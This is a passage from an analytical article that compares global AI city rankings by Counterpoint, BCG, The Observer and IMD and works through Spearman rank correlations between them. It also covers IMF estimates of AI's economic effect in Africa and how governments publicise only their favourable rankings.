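Higher productivity also attracts investment, which roughly doubles the effect on output. After a decade, output would be 0.4% higher under current conditions and 4% higher in the best case. Goko, reporting on the paper for Reuters in July 2026, wrote that the gain could be negligible without reforms.

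The low estimate may be somewhat too low. The IMF team took its adoption rates from Microsoft's data on Windows devices, but 85% of the people in Afrobarometer's survey go online mainly by phone. Microsoft adjusts for phones, though perhaps not by enough. If the true adoption rate were twice as high in every sector, the productivity gain under current conditions would double to 0.4%, which would still be only a fifth of the best-case gain.

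AI could add $1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035, according to a report for the African Development Bank described in WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). That is nearly a third of the continent's current annual output. If it means extra output in 2035 alone, it is about eight times the IMF's best case. If it is the total over the decade, the two are fairly close, because a gain that rises evenly to 4% in the tenth year adds up to about 22% of one year's output. The two figures also cover different regions, since the bank's is for all of Africa.

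The claims by BCG and the IMF team are largely compatible. BCG says that a city can begin without world-class infrastructure, and the clinics and text messages support this. The IMF paper is about what it would take for AI to raise a whole region's income, and the missing infrastructure it describes is basic. About half of sub-Saharan Africa's people lack reliable electricity. Power cuts are routine for 78% of firms and cost them 8.4% of annual sales on average, and 86% of Nigerian firms own or share a generator.

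The two studies also cover different people. In the IMF's best case, more than 40% of the extra productivity comes from farming, which BCG's survey of big cities would barely include. And much of what city residents do with chatbots, such as homework or getting advice on a rash, may help them without adding much to measured output. So Lagos could have some of the world's most enthusiastic AI users and still get very little economic growth from them.

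## Do other city rankings agree?

Other rankings mostly agree with Counterpoint about which cities are strong, but not about their order. Eleven of the top 15 cities in Counterpoint's 2026 edition are also in BCG's top 15, but Singapore is first in one list and 11th in the other. In the latest indexes from Counterpoint, BCG, The Observer and IMD, Dubai always ranks 14th or higher and Abu Dhabi 20th or higher. Riyadh ranks below both in every ranking where its position is public, except the ranking of innovation clusters.

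### Where six cities rank

The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, first published its AI Cities Index in September 2026. *East Asian Cities Threaten US AI Dominance*, a 2026 press release for the index, describes it as being about building, financing and integrating AI. According to Al Bayan, the index covers 57 cities in 36 countries and has 50 sub-indicators in seven categories, including public investment and research. Tortoise Media, which bought The Observer in 2025, already compiled the Global AI Index, a country ranking with very similar categories, so the city version probably adapts that method.

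The similar names have already caused at least one mix-up. When 24 Horas reported Counterpoint's 2026 results, it linked the name of the index to The Observer's page, whose ranking has San Francisco first and Singapore tenth. A third AI Cities Index, from the data and AI company SAS, covers only the UK. Digital Watch's *Manchester tops UK AI city ranking for third consecutive year* reports that Manchester is the index's leading city outside London.

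IMD's Smart City Index 2026 covers 148 cities and measures how residents experience technology, infrastructure and governance, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai, Abu Dhabi top Arab cities in IMD Smart City Index*. A city could rank well with very little AI. The Global Innovation Index ranks clusters (areas with many inventors and researchers) by their patents, scientific papers and venture capital deals.

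| Ranking | What it measures | Dubai | Abu Dhabi | Riyadh | Singapore | London | Hong Kong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterpoint 2025 | AI projects, infrastructure, universities, start-ups | 4 | 8 | 36 (reported) | 1 | below 8 | 6 |
| Counterpoint 2026 | Similar, with city apps added | 4 | 3 | below 15 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| BCG 2026 | Use of technology to serve residents and businesses | 2 | 20 | 33 | 11 | 1 | 36 |
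| The Observer 2026 | AI investment, research, development and business | 14 | 11 | below 11 | 10 | below 5 | below 5 |
| IMD Smart City 2026 | Residents' experience of technology and services | 6 | 10 | 24 | below 6 | 4 | below 6 |
| Innovation clusters 2026 | Patents, papers and venture capital deals | outside top 100 | outside top 100 | 92 | – | – | – |

The Observer's top five are San Francisco, New York, Seoul, Beijing and Paris. *Paris Outpaces London as Europe's Top AI City* (2026), another press release for the index, puts Paris ahead of London.

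BCG ranks Riyadh 33rd out of 61 cities, just below the middle, while Counterpoint reportedly ranks it 36th out of 100, ahead of 64 others. IMD's ranking of 24th out of 148 is better than either. The BCG and Counterpoint lists differ in length and contain different cities, so the similarity between 33 and 36 is probably a coincidence.

Some of the differences between the rankings are smaller than they look, because BCG's scores are close together. Dubai is second with 80 points, only four more than Singapore in 11th. New York, Washington and Amsterdam also have 80, as Andrews notes, so Dubai ties with them for second on the published scores. Hong Kong's low rank reflects a larger gap, since its 63 points are 13 fewer than Singapore's and only 11 points separate BCG's sixth city from its 33rd. BCG puts Riyadh four points above Hong Kong, although Counterpoint's 2025 edition ranked Hong Kong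 30 places higher than Riyadh.

### How closely do the orders match?

A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. The usual version, Spearman's coefficient, is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

To compare Counterpoint's 2026 top ten with BCG's ranking, we renumber those ten cities from 1 to 10 in BCG's order. We then square the difference, d, between each city's two numbers.

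| City | Counterpoint 2026 | BCG place | BCG order among the ten | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 1 | 11 | 7 | 36 |
| Seoul | 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Abu Dhabi | 3 | 20 | 9 | 36 |
| Dubai | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| San Francisco | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| London | 6 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Beijing | 7 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Shanghai | 8 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Shenzhen | 9 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 10 | 36 | 10 | 0 |

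The squares add up to 142. For n cities, the formula is:

coefficient = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With ten cities, the coefficient is 1 − 852 / 990, or about 0.14. Two random orders of ten cities would agree at least that well about a third of the time. The result also depends heavily on a few cities. Without Singapore and Abu Dhabi, the coefficient would be 0.55.

The coefficient of 0.14 probably understates the agreement, because it covers only cities that Counterpoint rates highly. Two rankings of 100 cities could agree exactly on which cities belong in the first ten, the second ten and so on, but order the cities within each ten at random. Their coefficient would be about 0.99 over all 100 cities but would average zero within the top ten.

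Counterpoint has made only its top 15 public, so outsiders can't calculate the coefficient for all the cities on both lists. Adding the cities Counterpoint ranks 11th to 15th raises the coefficient only to 0.22, mainly because BCG ranks New York third and Washington fourth, while Counterpoint ranks them 13th and 14th.

The overlap between the lists is more favourable, with 11 cities in both top 15s. If BCG had drawn its top 15 at random from its 61 cities, about four of them would also be in Counterpoint's. Only BCG's top 15 includes Amsterdam, Berlin, Vienna and Copenhagen, and only Counterpoint's includes Abu Dhabi, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Bengaluru. So the two firms largely agree on the strong American and Chinese cities, and disagree about how Europe compares with the rest of Asia.

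The same calculation works for other pairs of rankings. The last two rows of the next table cover the eight cities whose order is known in all three indexes: San Francisco, New York, Seoul, Beijing, Singapore, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Boston.

| Rankings compared | Cities | Spearman's coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterpoint 2025 and 2026 | Top eight of 2025 | 0.57 |
| Counterpoint 2026 and BCG | Top ten of Counterpoint 2026 | 0.14 |
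| Counterpoint 2026 and BCG | Top 15 of Counterpoint 2026 | 0.22 |
| Counterpoint 2026 and The Observer | Eight cities | −0.10 |
| BCG and The Observer | Eight cities | 0.40 |

The correlation between Counterpoint's two editions is only 0.57, mostly because Abu Dhabi rose and Beijing fell. That makes 0.57 a fairer benchmark than 1 for agreement between two different firms. The Observer's order has no visible relation to Counterpoint's, despite the indexes' similar names. With only eight cities, a change in one city's rank could change any of these correlations a lot.

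### What the compilers count

London leads BCG's outcomes domain, which makes up a quarter of the total score. This helps London against cities with more AI projects, but a city's good schools and well-paid jobs may have little to do with AI. Consultancy.uk's *London the world’s ‘most intelligent city’ according to BCG AI benchmark* (2026) similarly says it is open to interpretation how far AI is improving outcomes for Londoners.

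Paris does better when a ranking counts money and research. It is fifth in The Observer's ranking but 31st in BCG's, and it isn't in Counterpoint's top 15. Its well-funded AI companies and research laboratories should raise its score in The Observer's categories, while BCG gives more weight to public services and how residents use them.

Abu Dhabi's rank varies almost as much within The Observer's index as between indexes. Al Bayan gives its result in each category:

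| The Observer's category | Abu Dhabi's score | Place among 57 cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating environment (rules and institutions) | 77.9 | 5 |
| Public investment | 36.2 | 6 |
| Private investment | 18.4 | 7 |
| Development | 26.0 | 11 |
| Research | 6.8 | 27 |
| Commercial ecosystem | 4.2 | 30 |
| Infrastructure | 25.2 | 33 |

If the seven categories count equally, the operating environment accounts for 40% of the city's points. That category is similar to AI governance, where Counterpoint gave Abu Dhabi full marks. An index that gave more weight to research or commercial activity would rank the city much lower.

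The infrastructure result is surprising because Abu Dhabi is known for its data centre plans. BCG ranks the city among its ten best for enablers, a domain that includes infrastructure, and Counterpoint gave it the maximum score for mobile broadband. But the three compilers define infrastructure differently. BCG's measures include the number of connected devices and "living labs", districts where companies test new technology with residents. The Observer includes computing capacity, and most of Abu Dhabi's largest data centre campus did not yet exist.

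Haag (2025) warns in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, that weighting and adding up measures in a composite index can hide important differences like these. The note instead compares countries on separate measures. The Observer's category results allow the same kind of comparison for cities.

Scaling also affects how far apart cities score. BCG scales four of its six core indicators against the 75th percentile, the value that a quarter of cities exceed. It doesn't publish the formula, but a common approach gives full marks to every city at or above that value. Suppose the leading city has 200 AI services and the 75th percentile is 80. A city with 80 services would get 100 out of 100 under that approach, but only 40 if scored against the leader. If BCG uses this approach, it would bunch strong cities together and give Singapore no extra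 credit for being far ahead on a measure.

### Which cities and whose opinions?

The choice of cities affects every rank. IMD's third city, Geneva, is not among BCG's 61, and it is probably too small for Counterpoint's list of large metropolitan areas. The consultancy Deloitte and partners including Nvidia studied 250 cities, and Edinburgh was the only British city Deloitte named an "AI Leader", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh named the UK's leading AI city*. BCG's list doesn't include Edinburgh, so BCG couldn't have ranked it above London.

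BCG's list includes five Saudi cities and four Chinese ones, counting Hong Kong. Medina's economic output alone would hardly have put it on the list, so BCG's other criterion, relevance as an intelligent city, must have helped. Four of the report's seven authors work in BCG's Dubai or Riyadh offices, and one of them advises governments in the Middle East. This may have influenced which cities they chose, but there is little sign that it raised the scores, since the four Saudi cities other than Riyadh rank between 37th and 54th.

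Innovation cluster rankings are hard to compare with city rankings because the compilers draw each cluster around the places where inventors and researchers work, not along city borders. Hong Kong, for example, shared first place with Shenzhen and Guangzhou in 2025 and has no rank of its own. Riyadh's cluster may also have little to do with AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh Ranked Among Top 100 Global Innovation Clusters* (2026) names the chemicals company SABIC and the oil company Aramco as the cluster's main sources of innovation.

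BCG and IMD survey residents, and Counterpoint appears not to. Dubai and London do well in both survey-based indexes, but Abu Dhabi doesn't benefit from the surveys, so they can't explain the whole pattern. The difference in method is clearest for TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government app. Counterpoint's analysts gave it full marks, but BCG measures how often residents use city apps and how satisfied they are, and it singles out London and Dubai for satisfaction. Abu Dhabi isn't in BCG's top ten for adoption, the domain that includes apps.

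Jeddah, 45th overall, is in that top ten, but Riyadh isn't. BCG's adoption domain covers much more than AI, so this is weak evidence about chatbot use. Still, it is the only result in these rankings that gives some support to the October reports' remark about slow adoption in Riyadh, and it suggests that any such problem doesn't affect all Saudi cities.

Surveys also have weaknesses. In earlier editions, IMD interviewed about 120 residents per city each year, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points on a single question. IMD reduces this error by combining many questions and several years of answers. It is harder to correct for people judging their city against their expectations. Residents who have seen services improve quickly may rate them above equally good services elsewhere. In countries that punish criticism of the government, some people may also be reluctant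 to complain.

Some compilers survey professionals instead. Z/Yen, a London research firm, ranks commercial and financial centres on technology by combining 141 statistical measures with an online questionnaire. Z/Yen's *The Smart Centres Index 13* ranks Singapore first, London third and Abu Dhabi ninth. Its 364 respondents gave 2,030 assessments, an average of about 27 for each of the 76 centres ranked. People who rate several foreign cities may rely partly on reputation, which earlier rankings help to shape.

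### Which ranks do governments publicise?

Governments and local newspapers tend to publicise the rankings in which their cities do well. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai ranks second globally in the adoption of AI and intelligent technology* is about BCG's index, but Dubai came second overall, and adoption is only one of the index's five domains. The office adds that Dubai is first for adoption, which fits the order of BCG's list, but doesn't mention that three other cities have the same overall score as Dubai.

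The media office also describes adoption as the domain with the strongest performance in the index. BCG wrote this about all 61 cities together, so high adoption scores were common. BCG also found that frequent users of generative AI were more positive about its future impact. The media office reported this as higher "public trust", which BCG's chart doesn't measure. These changes are small, but each makes the result sound more impressive or more closely connected with AI.

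In April 2026, Riyadh Municipality (2026) announced that the city had risen from 27th to 24th in a different ranking, IMD's Smart City Index, and credited digital governance and greater participation by residents. It offered no evidence linking the rise to either. A rise of three places among 148 cities is small for an index that relies on surveys, and it could easily be chance.

Newspapers can also choose a cut-off that flatters both Emirati cities. When the two came sixth and tenth in IMD's ranking, Gulf News ran Al Amir's *Dubai, Abu Dhabi rank among world’s top 10 smartest cities*. When they came 11th and 14th in The Observer's, Al Bayan used the top 15. When they came second and 20th in BCG's, Aletihad ran *Dubai and Abu Dhabi rank among top 20 in Intelligent Cities Index* (2026). All three descriptions are accurate, but the first omits that both cities had fallen since IMD's 2025 edition,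 when Dubai was fourth and Abu Dhabi fifth. The National's *Dubai claims second place in global ranking of cities using AI* (2026) mentions Abu Dhabi only in its last line, which describes 20th place as a strong result.

If there are enough rankings, almost any city will do well in at least one. Suppose a city is equally likely to place anywhere from 10th to 40th in each of six rankings. Its average place would be 25th, but its best would typically be about 14th, so a press office that announced only the best would make the city look about 11 places stronger than its average. Riyadh's four known places are 24th, 33rd, 36th and 92nd. The municipality announced the 24th, although BCG's ranking and the 2026 list of clusters had not yet come out at the time.
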